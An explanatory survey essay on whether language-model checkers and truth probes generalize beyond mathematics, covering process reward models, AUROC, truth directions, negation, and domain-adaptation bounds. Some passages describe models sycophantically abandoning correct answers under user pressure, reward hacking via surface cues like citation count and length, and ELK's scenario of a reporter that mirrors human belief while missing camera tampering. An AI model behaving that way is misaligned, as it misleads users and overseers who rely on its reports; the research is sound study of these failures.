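# Is verification one general skill or many? What the evidence says about checkers outside their training domain

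## What it would mean for checking to be a single skill

A verifier, or checker, is a language model that estimates whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several answers from another model, to filter training data, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Most verifiers learn from mathematics and computer code, where a program can easily compare a number with the known result or run a set of tests. Answers in law, medicine and history are harder to check. How far a mathematics checker can be trusted in those subjects depends on whether it learned a general ability to tell right answers from wrong ones or a set of habits that fit mathematics.

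Suppose such a checker receives this invented legal argument: a builder broke a contract in March 2015, the law allows six years to sue, and the client sued in May 2022, so the client sued in time. The checker should reject it, which takes only subtraction, because more than seven years had passed. If the argument said "ten years" instead of "six years", it would be consistent and its arithmetic would be correct. But if the statute actually allows six, the conclusion would still be wrong, and the checker could not find the error from the text alone.

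*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on real questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 16 solutions to each of 145 multiple-choice law questions from MMLU-Pro, a college-level exam benchmark. The most common answer was right 35.93% of the time. Five checkers trained on mathematics then scored the solutions, and each solution's vote counted in proportion to its score. Accuracy changed by between −0.21 and +1.31 points, at best the equivalent of two more correct answers. On mathematics questions, the same checkers added between 1.67 and 4.80 points. Further training one of the five on other MMLU-Pro questions from many subjects, including law, raised law accuracy to 43.86%. So a checker could learn to detect something in the law solutions that training on mathematics had taught it very little about.

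### Checkers, judges and probes

An outcome reward model is a verifier that gives one score to a whole solution. A process reward model (PRM) gives each step a score between 0 and 1. Comparing whole solutions requires a single score for each, and Zeng and colleagues used the lowest step score, so a solution with step scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.10 gets 0.10. In the vote, each answer's total is the sum of the scores of the solutions that reach it. In an invented example, seven solutions reach B with an average score of 0.4 and five reach C with an average of 0.8, so C wins by 4.0 to 2.8.

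The name "process reward model" is used for two kinds of model. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a model that judges whether the current step is correct from a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the right final answer from that step. These judgments can differ because a bad step sometimes leads to a good answer. A popular way of labelling steps mixes them up by having a model finish the solution many times from a given point and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A checker trained on such labels has partly learned to predict a particular solver's success, which seems less likely to transfer to another subject than judging whether a step is correct.

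Verifiers also differ in form. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls those that return only a number discriminative, and those that write a critique before giving a verdict generative. A judge is a general-purpose language model that is prompted to assess answers, without special training for the job. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that changing a few words of the prompt could move a judge's score for finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions by 3 to 4 points. Some judges also solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution. A judge that works this way has no checking skill separate from its solving skill, so it will check legal answers about as well as it knows law.

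All of this concerns judging an answer without knowing the right one. Reference-based checking, in which the checker decides whether an answer matches a known correct answer, is much easier. For example, recognising that "72 months" and "six years" match takes little legal knowledge. Results on one task are therefore weak evidence about the other. Zeng and colleagues used a larger model to label their training solutions, and gave it both the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps. On a hand-checked sample from 30 questions, people agreed with 83% of its "no error" labels and 70% of its "error" labels. Without the answer and the definitions, agreement on those same two groups fell to 7% and 62%. Because the experiment removed both aids at once, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the missing answer, but the labeller's performance clearly depended heavily on the two together.

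Other research studies the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, instead of the checker's verdict. Researchers train a small classifier, usually linear, on these activations and call it a probe. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe predicts correctness best from the activations at the word that gives the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction if true and false items separate along it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

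The usual score for probes, and for many verifiers, is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, and a value below that means incorrect items tend to score higher. Orgad and colleagues count the distance from 0.5 in either direction, because a reversed ranking still carries information. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a correctness probe that fell to between 0.18 and 0.47 on a second dataset and treats this as failed transfer. Orgad and colleagues' convention would turn 0.18 into 0.82, a success, even though a reversed ranking is worse than no ranking for anyone relying on the checker.

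### Four views of what a checker learns

Here, transfer means performance in a domain that supplied no training data for the checker or probe. Most of the debate about transfer has been among researchers who train probes, so the competing views are stated in terms of truth directions. These views can reasonably be extended to trained verifiers, but they may not fully apply, because a verifier is a whole model with altered weights and may rely on more than one direction, or on none that a linear probe would find.

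The most hopeful view is that models have one general ability to track truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) traces this view to studies from 2023 onwards, including work by Marks and Tegmark, that found truth directions transferred remarkably well across subjects and even to cases of strategic deception. If the view is right, training on mathematics mostly teaches a model to use an ability it already has. But the strength of any claim of generality depends on what was tested. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) suggests that its probe captures general properties of eventual correctness because the probe transferred between two datasets without retraining. One dataset contains school word problems and the other olympiad problems, so the result shows transfer across difficulty within mathematics.

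Orgad and colleagues argue instead that truthfulness information is "skill-specific" and that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth". In their tests on ten datasets, probes generalized mainly between tasks that require similar abilities, such as two kinds of factual recall. On this view, a checker is a set of domain-specific heuristics, and a mathematics checker has learned what wrong mathematics looks like.

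Ying and colleagues think both camps are partly right. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a single model contains directions at every level of generality, including some that work in all domains, some that work in a few related domains, and some that work in only one. A probe trained on a single domain picks up a mix of these directions, and it may fail elsewhere because the domain-specific ones dominate. Part of their evidence comes from training one probe jointly on several domains, including those used to test it. That probe did well on all of them, even where probes trained on one domain had failed on another.

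*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) raises a different doubt, that the signal that transfers may be general without being about truth. The paper separates objective correctness, whether an answer is right by an external standard, from self-judgement, whether the model endorses the answer when asked. In its example, a model computes 14 × 14 as 197 and, when asked separately, gives a probability of 0.86 that this is correct. Since models usually endorse right answers and reject wrong ones, a probe trained on correctness could have learned either variable, and only cases where the two conflict can show which. A probe that learned correctness should rank right answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses, and one that learned self-judgement should do the reverse. In four models of up to 14 billion parameters, the part of the signal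 that transferred between subjects followed self-judgement in these cases.

The table shows what each view implies for the kinds of evidence researchers have gathered. The entries are inferred from the views, and the people who hold them have not committed to every entry.

| View | Transfer to a new subject | Shared internal directions | Correlation of performance across subjects | Typical failures |
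|---|---|---|---|---|
| One truth-tracking competence | Large, and in both directions between any two subjects | One direction separates right from wrong answers everywhere | High, once knowledge of each subject is equal | Errors that turn on facts the model lacks |
| Bundle of domain heuristics | Near zero, except between subjects that need similar skills | Separate directions, close to right angles to each other | Low, once overall model strength is equal | Wrong answers in an unfamiliar subject that have the look of right ones in the training subject |
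| Graded mix | Partial and uneven; more varied training helps | Several directions, some broad and some narrow | Moderate, with clusters of related subjects | Kinds of error that no training subject contained |
| Signal of endorsement | Good where the model's opinions are mostly right, below chance where it is confidently wrong | A shared direction that follows self-judgement | Follows the model's own accuracy in each subject | Mistakes the model would make itself |

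Some kinds of evidence distinguish one general checking skill from many better than others. Correlation across subjects is weak evidence on its own, because a larger model knows more law and more chemistry than a smaller one and will check both better whether checking is one skill or many. Good transfer could reflect either a competence that tracks truth or a signal of endorsement, and a test can separate the two only if it contains enough confident mistakes. Poor transfer from one domain to another does not refute a general signal, since Ying and colleagues note that the training may have failed to isolate it. Their remedy is joint training, but they partly concede that the direction it finds could be several specific directions added together. Such a combination is less likely to pass a leave-one-domain-out test, which trains on all domains but one and tests on the one left out.

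### Procedure, knowledge and readiness

Checking can be divided into three parts, though the four views treat it as one thing that is either general or not. A checker needs a procedure for finding errors, such as looking for contradictions, redoing the calculation, or trying a test case. It also needs knowledge of the subject and a readiness to report the errors it finds.

The invented limitation argument shows that the checking procedure could be fully general even if the knowledge is not. A checker that compares every statement with every other and redoes every subtraction will catch the error in the six-year version, and the same kind of error in any subject that uses dates. The same procedure, perfectly executed, finds nothing wrong with the ten-year version, because only someone who knows the statute can spot that error. The error types Zeng and colleagues used to manufacture faulty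 reasoning steps differ in the same way. A checker can tell from the text alone that a step contradicts an earlier one or misreads the question, but needs outside knowledge to tell that a step misstates a fact.

Descriptions of legal checking support this. In *LexReward* (2026), Cai, Dai and colleagues worked with legal experts to divide the quality of a legal answer into style, elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and the chain of reasoning. A mathematics checker might be able to assess whether the chain repeats itself or has its steps in a sensible order, but checking whether it cites the right statute requires legal knowledge. *LegalOne* (2026) treats accurate command of the statutory text as a prerequisite, since a mistake there affects everything that follows. Other systems do not separate these checks. *LegalReasoner* (2025), for example, trains a step checker whose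 "correctness" label covers both agreement with the facts of the case and sound legal logic, so a low score does not show which was at fault.

There is some direct evidence that the parts of checking transfer differently. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained reward models mainly on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, and tested them on American questions. One model gained 16.2 points on yes/no questions about state housing statutes but only 4.3 on bar examination questions, which involve tangled scenarios and competing conclusions. The paper interprets this to mean that checking an answer against a supplied text transfers more readily than reasoning tied to a jurisdiction. The two tests differ in format as well as in the law they require, so the comparison is only suggestive. Legal knowledge alone is also not enough. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning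 LLMs* (2026), which tested solving legal problems rather than checking answers, found that two specialised legal models built on older base models averaged 0.37 and 0.45, against 0.75 for the best general-purpose model.

Readiness is the easiest of the three to overlook. Ying and colleagues built a dataset of what they call sycophantic lying. They recorded a model's answer to a science question, asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched. Since the first answer shows what the model would say without the note, these cases show that a checker can hold a correct opinion and withhold it. A checker can also be too ready to find fault. When the labelling model of Zeng and colleagues lost its aids, agreement on the solutions it had passed fell from 83% to 7%, so it must have begun faulting nearly all the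 solutions that people considered sound.

A checker that is uniformly too lenient or too strict in a new subject can still score right answers higher than wrong ones. Its AUROC then stays high while its accuracy at a fixed cut-off falls, and moving the cut-off restores the accuracy. Comparing AUROC with accuracy is an easy way to spot a checker that accepts answers too readily or not readily enough. The comparison does not work for deference to a confident user, because deference shifts only some verdicts.

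### Measuring how much transfers

A raw gain in a new subject is hard to interpret without knowing how much there was to gain. The transfer share puts the gain on a scale. Let *B* be accuracy in the new domain before any training as a checker, *T* accuracy after training in another domain, and *D* accuracy after training in the new domain itself. Then

transfer share = (*T* − *B*) / (*D* − *B*).

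In an invented example, a checker for legal answers is right 62% of the time before training, 68% after training on mathematics, and 80% after training on law. Training on mathematics raises its accuracy by 6 points and training on law by 18, so the share transferred is 6/18, or one third.

The formula gives a fair comparison only if both sides use the same starting model, the same test questions and similar amounts of training data. It becomes unstable when *D* is close to *B*, and it turns negative when the outside training does harm. The result also depends on the direction of transfer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a probe of a model's self-verification reached an AUROC of 0.934 when it moved from sentence-inference problems to trivia, but 0.587 in the other direction. A single figure for transfer between the two subjects would hide that difference.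 As a rough example of the formula, Zeng and colleagues' mathematics checker gained 0.97 points over plain voting in law, and the version they later retrained on many subjects gained 7.93, which gives a share of about one eighth. This estimate is loose because plain voting stands in for an untrained checker and the later version was trained on much more than law.

If mathematics training gives a checker one third of the improvement that law training would, there are several possible explanations. The checking procedure may have carried over whole and make up a third of what law training teaches, or a little of everything may have carried over. The model may simply have become quicker to say "wrong", which raises accuracy if it was too lenient before. Or it may have learned a surface cue, such as length, tone or format, that correlates with correctness but doesn't make an answer correct. If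 long, tidy, numbered answers are more often right in both mathematics and law, a checker can improve in law by favoring tidy answers.

The experiment therefore also needs a baseline that uses only the cues. Researchers can train a simple classifier on the length and formatting of the same mathematics answers and test it on the same legal ones. Suppose it scores 66% in the invented example. A program without access to the argument could then have earned four of the six points of apparent transfer, and measuring from 66% lowers the share from one third to (68 − 66)/(80 − 66), or one seventh. This correction is crude, since the checker may have earned its points another way, but the one third means little without it. In law, the style score in Cai and colleagues' framework would be a natural baseline, because it measures how closely an answer resembles the prose of Chinese court documents,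 regardless of the question. For probes, the baseline can also include the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. When Orgad and colleagues subtracted the score obtainable from those probabilities, most of the apparent transfer disappeared.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions with a reward that checked only surface cues: citation count, density of legal jargon and length. On 16 yes-or-no legal tasks, the model's accuracy fell from 0.500 (chance) to 0.072, mainly because it stopped giving answers in the required form. But every case name they extracted passed a structural check, and they concluded that only looking the names up in a case database could verify them.

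## Theoretical reasons for and against a general checker

Some checks, such as checking a subtraction or whether a conclusion follows from its premises, don't depend on the subject. From "every A is a B" and "this is an A", it follows that "this is a B", whatever A and B stand for. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a formal definition of a verifier that would apply to law as well as algebra. The verifier receives a problem, the steps so far and one new step, and answers yes if the new step is a legitimate inference from what came before.

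But ordinary arguments leave premises out. "The tenant stopped paying rent, so the landlord may end the lease" follows only if some rule connects the two, and the checker has to supply it and know whether it holds. Mathematical solutions skip steps too, but a checker trained on mathematics has seen the missing ones many times. So logic supports a general ability to catch errors that are visible on the page. How much that ability helps in a given subject depends on how many of the subject's errors are visible in this way, which can only be determined from data.

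### Why predicting text could produce a truth signal

Another reason to expect generality is that language models are first trained to predict the next word in text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. If so, after text claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can predict better if it represents the claim as false, because "the Earth is flat" is then more likely to follow.

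They tested the idea in an artificial language in which every text has four words: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the generator picks both at random. A model that has memorized the correct pairs can predict the second attribute in a true text, but it does better still if it checks the first pair and lowers its confidence when that pair is wrong. With a very large vocabulary, the average saving per text is

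H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is one bit when half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The simplest version of the model has a single layer and is simple enough to follow by hand. At the second subject, the model averages contributions from the words so far. After training, each subject adds its correct attribute to the average and subtracts itself, and each attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. After "France Paris", all the terms cancel, because France adds Paris and subtracts France, while Paris adds France and subtracts Paris. After "France Rome", France still adds Paris and subtracts France, but Rome adds Italy and subtracts Rome, so four terms remain. If every term has size 1, the squared length of their sum is 0 in the true case and 4 in the false one.

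The model then normalizes its activations by dividing them by their total length. When the first pair has cancelled, this length is small, so the division magnifies what is left, including the stored answer for Japan, and the model confidently predicts "Tokyo". When four stray terms remain, the length is greater and the model spreads probability more evenly across possible answers. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in a model with this structure, normalization also places true and false texts on opposite sides of a plane, which gives a truth direction. Without normalization, no plane separates them at the attribute word.

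In a version with 512 subjects and 99% true texts, the model memorized the pairs within 1,000 batches of training, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. Small transformers trained on simple English facts went through the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, putting two false sentences rather than two true ones before a factual statement made the correct ending 4.55 times less likely.

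A truth direction can therefore arise without anyone labelling a statement as true. But the mechanism compares a statement with the model's memory, and "true" in the toy world means only the attribute that most often follows a subject in training, so a common enough misconception would count as true. A new legal argument has no stored counterpart, and the mechanism can't detect a bad inference in it. The toy language also contains only one kind of fact, and the English experiments used one relation at a time, such as where someone works. A general checker needs transfer between relations, which Ravfogel and colleagues left to future work.

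Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also thin. In 2,913 news articles, both events were labeled "false" in 0.09% of pairs of event mentions from the same article, about twice the rate expected by chance. But these labels record whether an event happened, so if an article reports that a minister did not resign, the resignation is labeled "false" even when the report is true.

Whether a model's truth signal carries over from one subject to another may depend on who wrote its training text. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues argue that a model can form a general notion of truth only if truthful sources have features in common. They trained small models on equations from four invented agents, using operators that each had a right and a wrong interpretation. In one version, two agents were mostly right about every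 operator and two were mostly wrong. In the other, each agent was right about a different set of operators. They then trained a probe on half the operators to predict whether the model would answer truthfully, and tested it on the other half. The probe did better in the version where the same agents were mostly right about every operator.

Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions from the same collection rose from 32% to 58%, as rated by humans. On a separate set of misconceptions it rose from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. They note that "no" is often the right answer in the first collection, so a surface pattern may explain part of the gain there. A probe could also use the question alone to predict, somewhat better than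 chance, whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. Because this signal exists before the answer does, it can't be a check of that answer. It more likely reflects the model's estimate of what kind of text it is continuing, which is a poor guide for a checker because language models write wrong answers in the same careful style as right ones.

### Where checking is cheaper than solving

Much of the optimism about verifiers rests on the belief that checking is easier than solving. Checking a completed Sudoku is plainly easier than solving one. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate, which is evidence that a fast procedure can check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on John D. Cook's blog, gives the example of large prime numbers. Proving that such a number is prime takes a lot of computation, but it can produce a certificate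 that others can verify quickly. Problems in NP are easy to check by definition, but that doesn't show that problems outside NP are easy to check. For example, it is trivial to write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives more everyday cases. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

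Many claims in law, history and medicine resemble the diet example. A historian's explanation of why a government fell rests on many documents, and no short extract settles it. Legal claims often concern an absence, such as that no exception applies or that no later court has overruled a decision. The post on Cook's blog points out that it is usually easier to show that a solution exists than that none does, because one example is enough. For a similar reason, it is easier to confirm an error than to confirm that an answer is correct. If the builder's lawyer writes "ten years", one line of the statute refutes it, but no single line could show that a whole legal opinion is sound. So outside mathematics, a checker may be more reliable when it confirms a specific objection than when it approves an answer.

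This argument concerns how much work checking takes, and it doesn't show that checking consists of many skills. One general checker could exist and need more time or more documents in history than in algebra. Where a question has a single right answer, checking need not take much more work than solving, because the checker can solve the problem itself and compare answers. People can also prepare certificates in advance, such as the answer keys and test cases Wei mentions. Supplying the statute along with the question would do the same for the builder's case. The argument does weaken the inference from success in mathematics to success elsewhere. Developers train checkers on mathematics and code because checking takes little work there, so a high score may be due as much to the subject as to the checker.

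### What the training labels leave open

Suppose every correct solution in a training set defines its variables, proceeds in short steps and ends with a boxed number, while the wrong solutions ramble. The rules "accept correct answers" and "accept answers that look like correct mathematics" then accept the same examples, and more examples of the same sort will not distinguish them. Developers can remove this ambiguity by adding wrong solutions in good style and correct ones in bad style, but others remain. For example, the rule "accept an answer if every step is a valid algebraic move" works throughout algebra but would reject even sound legal arguments, because their steps are not algebraic.

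Learning theory gives the limits of labels a precise form. Suppose there are |*H*| candidate verifiers and one of them is perfect. Balcan and colleagues show that

(1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

labelled solutions are enough to find, with probability 1 − δ, a verifier with an error rate of at most ε. For a million candidates, 5% error and 95% confidence, this comes to about 340 solutions, a remarkably small number. But the guarantee covers only new solutions from the same distribution as the training set. Balcan and colleagues also define a stronger verifier that, on most problems, accepts no faulty solution at all. That protects against a solver that keeps rewriting its answer until the checker lets it through. It doesn't protect against a change in the problems themselves, and moving from mathematics to law changes the problems.

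Requiring a verifier never to accept a faulty step can make it much slower to learn an unfamiliar subject. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) compares verifiers that learn from their mistakes while checking. A learner that may err in either direction can follow the majority of the candidate verifiers it has not yet ruled out, and with a million candidates it makes at most about 20 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a faulty step can make 999,999 for some sets of candidates, because it has to reject a step whenever even one remaining candidate would reject it, and each needless rejection may rule out only that candidate.

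*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible action. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. To predict that footage, the model must in some way represent the tampering, so the developers train an additional component, called the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening. They train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer. One possible reporter, the direct translator, translates the model's internal representation into human terms. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers in training, but their answers differ once the tampering is good enough to fool people.

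For a checker, the equivalent of the human simulator is a model that predicts the labeller's verdict. The difference hardly matters when a program labels answers by comparing final numbers, because the program is nearly always right, but it matters more when people or other models supply the labels. Christiano and colleagues point out that labelling mistakes give the human simulator an advantage, because it reproduces them. Zeng and colleagues used a labelling model, and people rejected a fair share of its labels. If those people were right, a checker that copied the labelling model would have fitted the training data better than a perfect checker. The direct translator reports only what the model knows, so if the model has memorized the wrong limitation period, an honest report will be wrong too.

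Christiano and colleagues reason from worst cases, so one plausible story in which training produces the human simulator is enough for them to keep looking for a better method. They also found it plausible that a reporter would generalize honestly, since the model already understands the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer, but this is difficult to guarantee. In *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original report, the Alignment Research Center considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. A reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers.

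Labels from one subject therefore can't guarantee a general checker, but training on them may still produce one if "correct" is the easier rule for the model to learn. If pretraining has already produced a usable truth signal, as in the argument from text prediction, learning to read that signal may be easier than learning what good mathematics looks like. If the signal is faint or covers only memorized facts, the appearance of good mathematics may be easier to learn.

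### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, separate two questions that are easy to confuse: whether one checker could serve both domains, and whether training in one domain would find it. Their theorem applies to any classifier *h* from a class *H* that is trained in a source domain and used in a target domain. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the data grow,

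target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + λ.

Here λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in *H* reaches. Two classifiers in *H* may disagree with each other at different rates in the source and in the target, and the divergence *d* is twice the largest such difference for any pair.

To prove the bound, let *h\** be a classifier whose source and target errors add up to λ. The target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h\** plus the rate at which the two disagree in the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement in the source by at most ½*d*, and their disagreement in the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

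Suppose a mathematics checker is wrong about 5% of mathematical solutions, half the divergence between mathematics and law is 0.30, and the best joint checker is wrong 2% of the time in mathematics and 4% in law. Then λ is 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, and the bound is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.41. A good checker for both subjects exists, but training on mathematics guarantees only that error in law will not exceed 41%, though it may be far lower. Guessing on a balanced test gives 50%. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues worked in every domain, although probes trained on one domain had failed in others. This suggests a small λ combined with a large divergence.

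The divergence measures how much the labels leave undetermined. If *H* contains two checkers that agree about all of mathematics and disagree about all of law, ½*d* equals 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A class as flexible as a large language model very probably contains such a pair. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate a divergence of this type without labelled answers, by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. Even a ½*d* of 0.30 is optimistic, because it would mean that the best classifier of the relevant kind could tell mathematics from law only 65% of the time, and a program that looked for equations would probably do better.

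A small λ doesn't prove that checking is one skill, either. A large model could contain a checker that classifies the subject and then applies separate rules for mathematics and law, and λ would be close to zero even though the two sets of rules had nothing in common. λ is more informative for a restricted class of checkers, such as linear probes on fixed activations. Estimating λ also takes labelled examples from the target domain, which developers usually lack.

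Even a modest number of such labels helps. If training minimizes a weighted average of the two domains' error rates, with weight α on the target, that average differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½*d* + λ). In the example, weighting the two domains equally cuts this bound from 0.36 to 0.18, although a small sample of legal labels makes the average harder to estimate.

In *VeriBound*, Rahman and Alsharari (2026) tried to calculate a numerical error bound for process reward models. They wanted to explain why FoVer, which trains checkers on steps labelled by formal logic tools, seemed to help with other kinds of reasoning. Their bound is PAC-Bayesian, meaning it averages over a range of possible trained models and adds a penalty for how far training moved that range from its starting point. It also adds the training error, the labelling tools' error rate, the divergence between training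 and test tasks, and some further terms. None of these can be negative, so the bound cannot be smaller than the divergence. Yet the paper lists a bound of 0.252 for a divergence of 0.30. It also gives inconsistent error rates, about 21% in one table and about 8% in another.

The numbers would not be useful even without these mistakes. Rahman and Alsharari measure divergence by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of steps in the two domains. Ben-David and colleagues had rejected essentially the same measure because it can't be estimated accurately from finite samples and it counts differences that no classifier in *H* could exploit. Mathematical and legal texts have so few steps in common that their total variation must be close to 1, and a bound of 1 or more on an error rate rules nothing out. The VeriBound formula also has no counterpart to λ, so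 it ignores differences in what counts as correct. It would give the same figure whether a single counterexample refutes a general statement, as in mathematics, or a rule can survive its exceptions, as in law.

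## Probes that separate true statements from false ones

Researchers looking for a general truth signal in a model usually start with short factual statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India". These are much simpler than the arguments a checker has to assess, but they allow a clean test. If a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about animals and Spanish vocabulary, the model probably represents something that true statements on all these subjects share.

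### How to build a probe

The researcher first collects several hundred statements whose truth is easy to establish. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, filled fixed templates, for example by pairing cities with right and wrong countries. The model reads each statement separately, and the researcher records its activations at one layer and one token. A token is the unit of text a model processes, usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For Llama-3-8B, this gives a list *h* of 4,096 numbers per statement. After subtracting the dataset's average, *μ*, the researcher fits a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a statement is true as

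*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·(*h* − *μ*))).

The researcher fits weights *w* that make *p* high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The fitted *w* is the truth direction. The researcher tests the probe on held-out statements from the same dataset and then, without retraining, on a different dataset.

To find which token a probe should read, Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2-13B whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. They replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with activations recorded for the same statement about Toronto. The answer shifted towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city's name, as expected, but also at the last word and the full stop, where the model seems to store information about the whole statement. Most later studies therefore read the last token. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) chose the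 layer where true and false statements differ most relative to the variation within each group, which was layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B.

An even simpler probe subtracts the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. Marks and Tegmark found that this difference of means transfers as well as logistic regression does, and that its direction has more influence on the model's output.

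A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it could in principle create a pattern that the model lacks. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights. On statements about animals, probes reached AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58 on the randomized model, against 1.0 on the trained one. A probe may also be detecting probable text instead of true text. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" even after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that works on both sets can't be relying on probability alone.

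### The trouble with "not"

In a 2023 leave-one-domain-out test, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on activations from statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same results, with an average accuracy of 82.8% at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, compared with 83.0% in the original. Accuracy in the original ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Prompting a model to label the statements itself, after three or five examples, gave only about 54% accuracy.

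However, all the training statements were affirmative. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated statements by inserting "not", the classifier failed. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not beyond them.

Marks and Tegmark suggested that a probe trained only on affirmative statements might succeed by detecting close association between terms instead of truth. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both the true statement "Beijing is in China" and the false statement "Beijing is not in China". Adding negated statements to the training set therefore prevents a probe from succeeding by detecting association alone. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic transferred to other topics and to new types of statement. By changing activations inside the model, Marks and Tegmark could also make it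 treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

Their results did not show whether the model had one truth direction or separate ones for affirmative and negated statements. Bürger and colleagues answered this by approximating each activation as

*a* ≈ *μ* + τ*t*_G + τ*p* *t*_P,

where *μ* is the average for the dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, *t*_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, *t*_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

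The formula makes it possible to work out when a probe will survive negation. Among affirmative statements, the true and false averages differ by 2(*t*_G + *t*_P), so a difference-of-means probe points along *t*_G + *t*_P. Among negated statements, the averages differ by 2(*t*_G − *t*_P). The gap that the affirmative probe finds between true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

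(*t*_G + *t*_P) · (*t*_G − *t*_P) = |*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|².

If *t*_G is longer than *t*_P, the probe transfers. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if *t*_P is longer, it ranks false statements above true ones. So a probe can fail completely on negated statements even though the model has a general truth direction.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from all topics but one and tested them on the topic left out. Along *t*_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along *t*_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, though the training data included neither. Their lie detector, which combines the two directions, was 94% accurate both on factual statements and on lies that models told in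 more realistic situations.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one about 0.10. Probes trained on affirmative city statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, as the formula predicts. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, the two directions explained about 0.33 each, and by layer 16 the general one explained more. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers transferred well to negated statements. Poulis and colleagues therefore consider the two-dimensional picture a description of one stage in a transition across layers, not a universal property of truth directions.

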